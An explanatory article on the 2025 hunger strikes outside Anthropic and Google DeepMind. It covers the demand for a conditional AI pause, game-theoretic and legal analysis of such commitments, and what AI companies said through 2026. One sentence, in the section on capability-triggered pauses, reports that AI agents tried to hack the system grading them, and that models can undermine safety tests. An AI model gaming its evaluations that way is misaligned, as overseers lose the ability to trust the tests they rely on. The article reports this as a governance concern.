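# The 2025 Google DeepMind hunger strike and the demand for a conditional AI pause

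## The two hunger strikes and what each demanded

In September 2025, three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of two artificial intelligence companies. Guido Reichstadter, an activist, sat outside Anthropic in San Francisco and called for a unilateral pause, meaning that the company should stop its work regardless of what its rivals did. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, and Denys Sheremet sat outside Google DeepMind in London and asked for a more limited, conditional pause. They wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt its most advanced work if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

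### What the strikers were afraid of

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. In September 2025, these included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set changes as new models launch, so a promise about "frontier models" applies to whichever models are most advanced when the promise takes effect. The companies that develop them are called the major labs, though people disagree about which companies qualify.

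In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, a first-person essay based on his conversation with Business Insider, Trazzi said the danger would come when AI could do AI research. Such a system could build a more capable successor, which could build another, with no human overseeing the process. He did not think the models of 2025 could cause a catastrophe by themselves, but he thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to do AI research before 2030.

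For this to end in disaster, the system would also have to do something terrible, and the usual explanation for why it might is that its goals don't match human goals. In *Inside the AI Resistance*, Morgan (2026) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which pursues that goal even if it means eliminating human beings. Morgan notes that experts disagree about how likely any of this is, and some worry more about people deliberately misusing powerful AI.

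Competition is thought to make all of this worse, because a company that stops to test a model carefully loses ground to one that doesn't. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has compared the situation to an arms race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, also criticized the race, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", in posts that Fortune (2026) and PBS quoted.

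In March 2023, more than a thousand technology leaders and experts signed an open letter calling for a halt to AI training. The halt was to last six months, according to Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Literally Starving Themselves*. Weeks later, Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

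### How the strikes went

Reichstadter last ate on the evening of 31 August and began protesting outside Anthropic on 1 September, which is probably why accounts differ by a day on when his strike began. On the first day, he gave the security guard in the lobby a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a meeting. He told The San Francisco Standard (*Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI*) that he would continue the strike until Amodei agreed to meet him.

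He was 45, and his history of protest made him unlikely to ask Anthropic for a carefully hedged statement. In April 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to demand that she declare a climate emergency, and that June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He came to San Francisco in 2024 and helped to found Stop AI, whose founders wanted to use civil disobedience, which a larger group, Pause AI, does not allow. Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks) and anything beyond it. Police had arrested him for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's offices, and he was facing trial. By Morgan's account he had left Stop AI in August 2025 after internal disputes, so he was fasting on his own behalf, although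 several news reports still introduced him as the group's founder.

Trazzi began his strike around 5 September. He was 29, had studied computer science and AI in Paris, and had worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that closed in 2024. He then moved into media, making a podcast, short videos and a documentary about AI policy. He also had friends at DeepMind. His inside knowledge of the company's field and his media experience both show in his demand, which its target could meet with one sentence to a journalist.

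Trazzi came up with the London protest himself, prompted by Reichstadter's. Reichstadter said nobody had coordinated the two beforehand, according to *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, Wilkins's article for the technology site Futurism. Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to take part and said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted.

Trazzi's fast lasted about a week. On Thursday 11 September he announced that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop. Prolonged fasting can cause lasting injury or death, and it endangered one of the three participants within days. Sheremet was still fasting on Saturday 13 September, when a Standard reporter listened in on a video call between him and Reichstadter. He had announced a fast of up to three weeks, which could have lasted until the last days of the month.

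Reichstadter's strike lasted the longest. He stopped after 30 days, around the end of September, without getting a meeting with Amodei. In his closing message he blamed governments as well as companies, and wrote of a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race".

### The wording of the demands

Sheremet, Trazzi and Reichstadter each published a written statement, and the three texts share much of their wording. All of them urge everyone at the company, from its directors to its ordinary staff, to do whatever they can to end the race towards more powerful general AI. Trazzi's and Sheremet's texts also include an identical sentence, absent from Reichstadter's, that begins "More concretely" and asks Hassabis for the conditional statement. Remmelt (2025) reposted Trazzi's text on the forum LessWrong in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*.

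Trazzi also described his request to Business Insider twice in the first days of the fast, for the essay and for a news report, *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes outside the offices*, and he worded it differently there.

| Where the wording appears | What other companies must do first | What the target should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter's statement | nothing | "immediately stop their reckless actions which are harming our society" |
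| Trazzi's and Sheremet's statements | "if all the other major AI companies agree to do so" | "halt the development of frontier AI models" |
| Trazzi in Business Insider's news report | "if the other frontier AI labs were to also stop doing so" | "not release any more frontier models" |
| Trazzi in Business Insider's essay | "if the other leading AI companies agree to the same" | "not to release another frontier model" |

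Promising not to release new models is very different from promising not to develop them, because a lab could keep the first promise while training stronger models and using them internally. Trazzi expects the trouble to start with this internal use, since an AI system can automate AI research without being sold to customers. A freeze on releases would cut off the sales that help pay for the next model, and outsiders could check it fairly easily because product launches, unlike training runs, are public. But it would do little to prevent the scenario he described in the same essay.

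He was probably speaking loosely rather than changing his mind. Both release versions come from conversations with Business Insider, which edited the essay for length and clarity. He wrote the development version himself, and Sheremet adopted it, so it is more likely to be the actual demand. However, people who learned about the strike through Business Insider saw the weaker release version.

The versions of the demand also differ in smaller ways that could matter to a company lawyer. In the written statement, DeepMind would halt once the other companies *agree* to halt, whereas in the news report it would halt once they actually stop. The companies included also differ. The statement covers "all the other major AI companies" without naming them. In the essay, Trazzi says restraint becomes possible if the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic commit. He leaves out xAI, even though he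 had just listed its model Grok among those approaching AGI.

Reichstadter's demand was also somewhat flexible, mostly in what would satisfy him. He told the Standard that he wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives through AI development and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that he wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He told Wilkins, "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation." An explanation is a far smaller demand than a shutdown, and Amodei could have given one quickly. Reichstadter did not object to all AI, either. He told Business Insider that "very limited systems" could do great things without the same risks, but that the race to "fully general superhuman systems" had to end.

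Reichstadter never made Anthropic's halt depend on anyone else's. The Standard obscured this difference when it reported that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", was asking for a halt if other companies paused too. Trazzi wrote in the essay, "This isn't about one lab unilaterally halting progress", and he told Business Insider that if enough lab leaders made the statement publicly, "you get global coordination around a pause".

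### Coverage and first reactions

The strikes drew a lot of press for a protest by three people. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered them, and *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, Trazzi's later request for money to make a film about the London strike, also lists The Telegraph, Sky News and Le Monde. Some of the coverage was unfriendly. The Telegraph called the strikers "Anti-AI Doom Prophets" in a headline quoted in *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley* (Murrell, 2025). The same article also pointed out that Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both signed the 2023 extinction statement while investing hundreds of billions in new models, which was much of the strikers' case.

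Some of the coverage left out the condition in Trazzi's demand. The Standard's headline described the strikers as "calling for an end to AI". Business Insider's photo caption described Trazzi as "demanding a halt to AI development", and the summary above his own essay said he was urging Hassabis "to halt new model releases", with no mention of other companies. Readers could find the full request below the headlines, at least in Business Insider, but those who read only the headlines would have had trouble telling the London demand from the San Francisco one.

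Neither company answered Business Insider's request for comment in time for its report of 8 September. The Standard reported a week later that Anthropic had made no public response, and Morgan wrote in February 2026 that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded to the protest. Months after the protest, Hassabis did say that he would pause if everyone else did.

It is harder to establish how DeepMind's staff viewed the strikers, because nearly all the evidence comes from Trazzi. He wrote during the strike that Google and DeepMind employees had stopped to offer support. *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (Trazzi, 2026), the post that accompanied his 22-minute documentary that January, repeats that the protest "received internal support from employees at DeepMind". He later reported many comments from friends at the company after the film's release, and took them as a sign that people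 were watching it internally. These claims are plausible given his contacts, but they are the organiser's own account, and they don't show whether a few sympathetic people stopped to talk or the strike started a real argument inside the company.

At Anthropic, Reichstadter was openly trying to reach the staff as well as Amodei. On the call with Sheremet, he retold the biblical story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people can be found there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic." No employee came forward publicly in the September coverage.

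Both men were among nearly 200 people who gathered outside Anthropic in March 2026 to demand that Amodei publicly commit to pausing, in a protest covered by Futurism. In late November 2026, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a new hunger strike at the same building. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) found him there on 2 December, his tenth day. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end his fast, but a promise to pause if the other labs do is not among them. The conditions range from a warning on every Anthropic product under the heading "AI might kill everyone" to a ratified treaty against further AI development. One would require Anthropic to halt all its AI research and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Another is that his health becomes too poor for him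 to continue.

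## How a conditional pause commitment works and where it can fail

Trazzi's demand makes sense for a company that might want AI development to stop but would not stop alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 joint statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the companies' situation to a problem from game theory in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

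### A game with two labs

Suppose there are only two labs, and each can either race or pause. The table gives one lab's score for each outcome, where higher is better. These scores and all the probabilities that follow are illustrative.

| | The rival races | The rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab races** | 1 | 4 |
| **The lab pauses** | 0 | 3 |

If the rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. If the rival pauses, the lab gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both labs race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if they both paused. If one lab pauses alone, it drops from 1 to 0 and its rival rises from 1 to 4.

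This analysis assumes that the labs prefer a joint pause to a race, but some executives may not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If a lab prefers a race to a joint pause, no wording of the commitment will get it to halt.

The 0 for a lone pauser is also open to dispute, because it assumes that the lab stays paused even if nobody follows. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for a pause that a company ends if its rivals keep going, and during which its researchers work on safety and products. Suppose a lab tries this for a tenth of the period that the game covers. It gets about 0.9 if the rival ignores it and about 2.7 if the rival joins after that, so pausing is worthwhile if the chance of the rival joining is above roughly 6%. This estimate is probably too favorable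 to pausing, since a lab that falls behind for a few months may never catch up, but a short unilateral pause need not be as bad as the table suggests.

### Two readings of the promise

A pledge of "I will halt if the others halt" makes each lab's halt depend on what the other labs do. Two labs could both make this pledge sincerely and keep racing without breaking their word, because each would be waiting for the other to stop.

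The promise can instead depend on what the other labs have *promised*. A comment under *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, a post about a San Francisco march in July 2026, calls this a "self-ratifying commitment". Each lab promises to stop developing more powerful AI "once every major AI lab commits to this policy". They all halt when the last lab signs, so none has to go first. Trazzi's written demand is closer to this version, because it asks only that the others agree to halt.

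Suppose a lab can only race or make the self-ratifying commitment, and everyone can check perfectly whether the others have halted. If the rival refuses to commit, the lab gets 1 either way, because its own commitment never takes effect and it keeps racing. If the rival has committed, the lab gets 3 by committing too, but only 1 by refusing, because the rival then keeps racing as well. So committing never does worse than racing and sometimes does better. The lab can't get 4 by racing while the rival halts, because the rival won't halt until the lab has promised to do the same.

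Irving doubts that companies would find a conditional pause easier to accept than a unilateral one. A conditional pause would commit them to acting on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behaviour, which he does not think companies tend to do. The self-ratifying version helps a little because signatures are public, but someone still has to decide whether a rival's statement, worded by its own lawyers, counts as the same promise.

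### Cheating and cheap promises

Checking will not be perfect. Suppose the rival has committed, but there is a probability q that it secretly keeps racing. A lab that honours its own commitment gets 3 if the rival is honest and 0 if it isn't, which averages 3(1 − q). Refusing to commit still gets it 1. Committing is better on average when 3(1 − q) > 1, or q < 2/3, so a lab could reasonably commit even if it thought the rival was more likely than not to cheat.

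That result assumes that being cheated is a modest loss. A lab that expects the winner of the race to gain overwhelming power might score being cheated at −10 instead of 0. Committing is then the better choice only when 3(1 − q) − 10q > 1, which means q must be below about 0.15 and the lab must be about 85% sure that its rival has stopped. So the people most frightened of AI have the strongest reason to want a joint halt, but they may also need the best evidence before they agree to one.

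The lab itself may also be tempted to cheat. If its rival honestly halts, the lab gets 3 by halting too and 4 by secretly racing. If inspectors would catch it with probability p, and both labs would then go back to racing, cheating gives it 4 − 3p on average. Halting is better for the lab only if p is above 1/3.

A conditional promise is also easy to make, because it may never take effect. If four rivals each join independently with probability 0.8, the chance that all four join is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 0.5 each, it is about 6%. An executive who is sure that one rival will refuse can get credit for promising to halt while expecting never to have to. A single lab's promise is therefore weak evidence that it wants to stop. But the rivals' decisions are unlikely to be independent, and the campaigners are counting on each public promise to make the next one easier to get, which it could.

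### What the promise has to spell out

Requiring more labs to join makes a pause more effective but gives more companies a veto. For its march in March 2026, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked each lab to stop if "every other lab in the world credibly does the same". Taken literally, that condition would let one small start-up block the pause. The group's event page also describes the 2025 request to Hassabis as covering every lab in the world, including those in China, which is broader than the text Trazzi published.

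*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal for a pledge by lab employees, names seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each of a lab's six rivals has a 0.8 chance of joining, the chance that all six join is about 26%. A shorter list would still have to include any lab that could overtake the others before the pause ends. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the labs he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need to include xAI as well.

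China is the hardest case for a conditional pause. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Goldstein (2026) argues that a global pause can't be achieved without Beijing. If the condition covers Chinese labs, American executives can promise to pause knowing that the condition depends on a government they don't control. If it leaves those labs out, the pause could start sooner, but companies would have to specify what happens when a Chinese lab catches up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a staged approach in which companies in democracies coordinate among themselves and their governments seek a deal with authoritarian states.

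The commitment also has to say which work stops. Even "no training" is ambiguous, because, as Irving points out, it could cover only frontier training runs or small-scale capabilities research as well. If the small experiments continue, labs can save up better methods and use them all as soon as the pause ends. Irving would let a company that pauses alone define the halt to suit its own teams, which is simpler. Companies that pause together need matching definitions, or one will give up more than another. Amodei's proposal, which he calls "pacing", would not meet any of these definitions, since he says it does not mean halting model training.

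The London demand has no end date and no condition for resuming development. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget something so valuable. She may be right, but a company's board would still want to know what would let it resume, and whether it could do so immediately if a rival cheated.

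### Pauses that start with a failed test

A capability-triggered pause deals with some of this by tying the halt to a test result. It begins when a model fails a safety test or reaches a set level of ability. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out such a scheme for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems.
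2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, investigates the model and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

The pause would also cover deployment and the publication of related research, and developers would restrict access to similar models already on the market. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run it: public pressure alone, a contract between developers, a single auditor for all developers, or a legal requirement. They found the single auditor especially promising because one organisation would apply the same tests to everyone and decide when work could restart.

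Waiting for a trigger has advantages over stopping immediately. Nobody has to give up current work, safety researchers can study more powerful models before the halt, and many people who would oppose a general ban can agree that a company shouldn't keep developing a model that has just failed a danger test. In an expert survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 respondents thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

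But the paper doesn't define the danger threshold or what makes another model "similar". A company that runs its own tests can arrange them so that its models pass, and a lab that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test as a chance to catch up. Models can now also undermine the tests. Amodei describes how, in the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that was grading them. The most dangerous models may be the best able to interfere with the tests that a pause depends on.

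### Could four executives arrange it?

*An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, April 2026) questions whether coordination is as hard as people assume. Grace names Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI is hugely dangerous and who together run much of the AI race. She suggests that if the four talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause, it would probably happen. She thinks they could win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the pause. She also suggests that they might be able to reach China's leader and offer him something he wants.

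Events that September partly bore Grace out, in that getting the executives to talk was not the obstacle. Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September, and the other three publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. However, Grace asks a series of good questions in her post without explaining how the policing would work.

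A conditional pause needs verification, so that companies or governments can check that others have really halted. In a June 2026 report that Goldstein quotes, Anthropic made verification a condition of any pause and warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The company pointed out that arms-control regimes took decades to build, and that anyone who kept going in secret could inherit the lead. The same AI chips can also be used to train a new model or to serve customers, so an inspector who finds a building full of them still has to work out which is happening. Goldstein argues that a pause would need physical monitoring of the chip supply chain, which runs through a few companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

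Checking is much easier inside a cooperative company. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and he committed Anthropic to this regardless of what its rivals did. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump later that month on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Evaluators with employee-level access could plausibly make American labs 85% sure that the others were complying, but they would not help detect a secret project in a country that had not let them in.

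On that problem, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) draws on academic papers to survey unilateral and bilateral methods of verification. Its scenario for using them starts only after a "warning shot", an alarming incident that falls short of catastrophe. If a deal requires that much fear, Grace's phone call to Beijing is probably not enough, though it would take very little effort to try.

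### Whether the law allows it

Competition law, or antitrust law in the US, tends to forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. Huamani reported that they argue the executives' public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. If the courts accept that distinction, the unilateral pause will carry the least legal risk, although it is the worst move in the game above. The self-ratifying commitment will carry the most, because each company's halt depends on its competitors' promises.

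Amodei had asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, but the administration dismissed the effort as an attempt to shut out competitors. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

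Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for cooperation between AI developers, but thought official guidance could be useful, such as a letter in which the Justice Department responds to a specific plan in advance. One of them raised a more serious problem, which is that a Supreme Court ruling on professional engineers arguably prevents the authorities from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Alaga and Schuett suggested that each developer could sign a separate contract with a third party instead of with its rivals, though they said they were not antitrust experts. A cautious company would probably add "if the law allows" to its promise, which would give it another reason not to pause.

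### A pledge by employees

The May 2026 proposal would bypass the executives. Each employee who signed would promise to stop capability work for at least K months, on the sole condition that at least N employees at every frontier lab signed too. The commitment would take effect once enough people had signed, without anyone else's approval. N and K would depend on a survey of what researchers would accept. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

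A website would keep the names secret until enough people had signed, but would publish a running count for each lab without identifying the lab. Even a count below the threshold would be informative, because signers would be risking their jobs, while a chief executive who makes a conditional promise may be risking nothing. That risk could also keep people from signing. Foreign researchers on some US work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were fired, and staff at Chinese labs could face worse than losing a job. The proposal also has no real way to confirm where people work without alerting their employers.

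A commenter objected that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers, so a walkout might not slow it much. The proposal's author replied that labs still needed their researchers, but accepted that researchers might not have much longer to make a major impact. Goldstein notes that a month later, AI models were producing 80% of Anthropic's code.

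## What AI companies said afterwards, and whether the protest caused it

In 2026, several AI executives and companies talked about slowing down or pausing, but how firmly they committed themselves varied widely. A personal opinion, such as an executive's answer in an interview, commits nobody to anything. An expectation is a company's forecast of its own behaviour, which it can revise without breaking its word. Trazzi had asked Hassabis for a commitment, which is a promise that outsiders could accuse the company of breaking.

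### Davos

The closest thing to an answer came in January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. When an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in, he replied, "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) identifies the interviewer as Emily Chang of Bloomberg and dates the conversation to 20 January.

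Hassabis's answer to Chang falls short of what Trazzi wanted. Trazzi had asked him to say what DeepMind would do, whereas Chang asked what he would advocate, and a chief executive can advocate a pause and be overruled by Google, which owns DeepMind. Chang's question also made the pause conditional on every country joining, while the written demand mentioned only the other major AI companies. The answer was a personal opinion that a successor would not have to share, so its value depended on Hassabis keeping his job. By 10 August, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) was calling him the "outgoing" chief executive.

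Hassabis also shared a stage at Davos with Amodei. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of The Economist, asked about the risk of a popular backlash against AI, and Hassabis said as part of his answer that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, though it would take some coordination. Amodei, who expects powerful AI sooner than Hassabis does, said he wished Hassabis's longer timeline were right. Minton Beddoes pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. He replied, according to the World Economic Forum transcript, that geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If the US stopped selling them chips, he said, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

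So Amodei thought the two companies could solve their part of the problem, and that China was the hard part. That should have encouraged Trazzi, whose written demand was about companies. But Amodei did not offer to act, and his remarks were also personal opinion.

### Anthropic replaces its pause commitment

Two years before anyone went on hunger strike outside its office, Anthropic had promised to pause under certain conditions. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version in force during Reichstadter's fast, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was still "a public commitment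 not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards. The commitment depended on the capability of Anthropic's models and applied regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The introduction to its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It still published recommendations for keeping risk low across the industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor quoted one executive as telling TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

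In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What would end a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | The argument is ready, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
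| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument for its own models | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, delaying as needed | Anthropic has caught up on safety |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic does not promise a delay |

The first promise comes close to a conditional pause. If every rival verifiably halted, Anthropic would presumably have clear evidence that none of them was about to build a highly capable model, so it would have to hold back until it could make its safety argument. Once it had made that argument, however, it could resume while the others were still stopped, which is not what Trazzi had in mind.

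The promise also covers only highly capable models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic narrowed this definition in July, writing that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would be without them.

These are real commitments, unlike anything said at Davos, but Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold. Its board can also rewrite the policy after consulting a separate trust, and the company issued four revisions between April and July. In the first, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the three promises don't cover, which commits it only to thinking about a pause.

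### The marches and Anthropic's June statement

Trazzi turned his request to Hassabis into a campaign aimed at several labs. He organised marches in San Francisco on 21 March and 11 July 2026 with the single demand that each lab commit to stop if the others credibly did the same.

Between the two marches, on 4 June according to Scientific American, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They added that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems for verifying that others had stopped, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slowed or paused too.

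Trazzi replied that "expects" is not a commitment, and he was right. The verification systems also don't exist yet, so nothing that rivals do today could satisfy the condition, and the wording "slow down or temporarily pause" lets Anthropic choose the milder option. Favaro and Clark noted that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they left those questions for later discussions with other companies, researchers and policymakers.

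Still, the June statement went further than Hassabis had. It was a company's published position, so it doesn't lapse when one executive leaves, and Anthropic said it would help build the missing verification systems. Anthropic preferred a joint pause because, Favaro and Clark wrote, a lab could pause alone immediately, but this would mostly change which company was in front.

Some critics thought the statement was insincere. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, linked it to Anthropic's upcoming stock market listing and said the company wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", as Outlook Business reported. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of warning about catastrophe and then racing ahead anyway. Marcus's charge is hard to test because, until someone builds a way to verify a pause, Anthropic loses nothing by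 stating the expectation. The amount of money and staff the company puts into building one would be better evidence of what it wants.

### From pausing to pacing

From July onwards, executives and employees mostly asked governments to act. Hassabis published an essay that month on a standards body and a possible coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he, Amodei and Altman basically agreed on a rough framework for regulation, in which outsiders would test frontier models before the public could use them. The agreement fell short of a pause, because companies can pass such tests without stopping development.

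The employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement of 28 July asks Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down now, so it is not an endorsement of Trazzi's campaign. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many of the signatories and told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". The many signatories expressed personal opinions, which do not bind their employers. The statement may still matter, because they are some of the people whose work would have to stop, and they want it to be possible to slow down.

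Amodei went further in September, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Anthropic committed only to the first step of his plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and had begun doing so by November. He called on governments to take the later steps, coordination within democracies and then with China. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Karpf also questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race.

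Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October then set a deadline for developing the idea, with plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In his second essay on pacing, in November, Amodei called for legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning limits on AI systems building their own successors. He still rejected a pause, but added that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This halt would not depend on what rivals did. Amodei gave no test for when it would apply, so nobody outside the company could tell when it was due.

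The same essay announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's latest frontier model, which Amodei said could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Johnson described a delay to the model's release, as did Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay to training. The distinction between release and training matters here, as it did in Trazzi's demand, because a company can keep using an unreleased model internally.

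In either case, Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals. Its shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it fits Irving's view that a short unilateral pause may cost a company less than people assume.

### Did the hunger strike cause any of this?

Trazzi credits his documentary about the strike with one of these events, Hassabis's answer at Davos. He released the film on 8 January, 12 days before the Bloomberg interview. On its fundraising page, he called the answer the film's main impact. He had received many comments from friends at DeepMind, so he assumed that people inside the company had watched the film and that this had "pressured Demis to make that comment". He added that the film might instead have led the journalist to ask the question.

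The first claim means that the film changed what Hassabis was willing to say, while under the second he might have given the same answer a year earlier if anyone had asked.

The best evidence that the strike had some influence is how closely Chang's question matched the strikers' demand. Interviewers often ask AI executives whether they should slow down, as Minton Beddoes did. But Chang asked about a pause that everyone else would join, which Trazzi had spent months trying to get Hassabis to discuss. The strike had also received a lot of press coverage, so a technology journalist could easily have heard of it. If DeepMind employees supported the strikers, as Trazzi says, the strike could plausibly have influenced Hassabis through them too.

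The documentary adds little to this. Trazzi made it partly to justify the strike, and offered it as a reply to a sceptic he had told during the protest that he was fairly confident the strike would do more good than harm. Its audience was also modest, with 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time, or under two minutes per view for a 22-minute film. That wouldn't matter if the right few people at DeepMind or Bloomberg saw it, but the only sign that they did is the comments from Trazzi's friends.

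Hassabis's history is the main reason to doubt the protest's influence. He refused to sign the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and later explained that a pause would have been useless unless the whole world stopped, including China, and someone monitored it. Chang's question assumed that this objection had been met. An interviewer who knew his views could have thought of the question without hearing of the hunger strike.

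In his explanation, he also argued against pausing even if everyone joined. Chips and data centres would keep improving during a long moratorium, he said, so far more people would be able to build dangerous AI when it ended. His answer "I think so" is hard to reconcile with that argument. He may have softened his view, or he may have given a quick answer to a hypothetical question. If he did soften his view, the strike is one of many possible causes.

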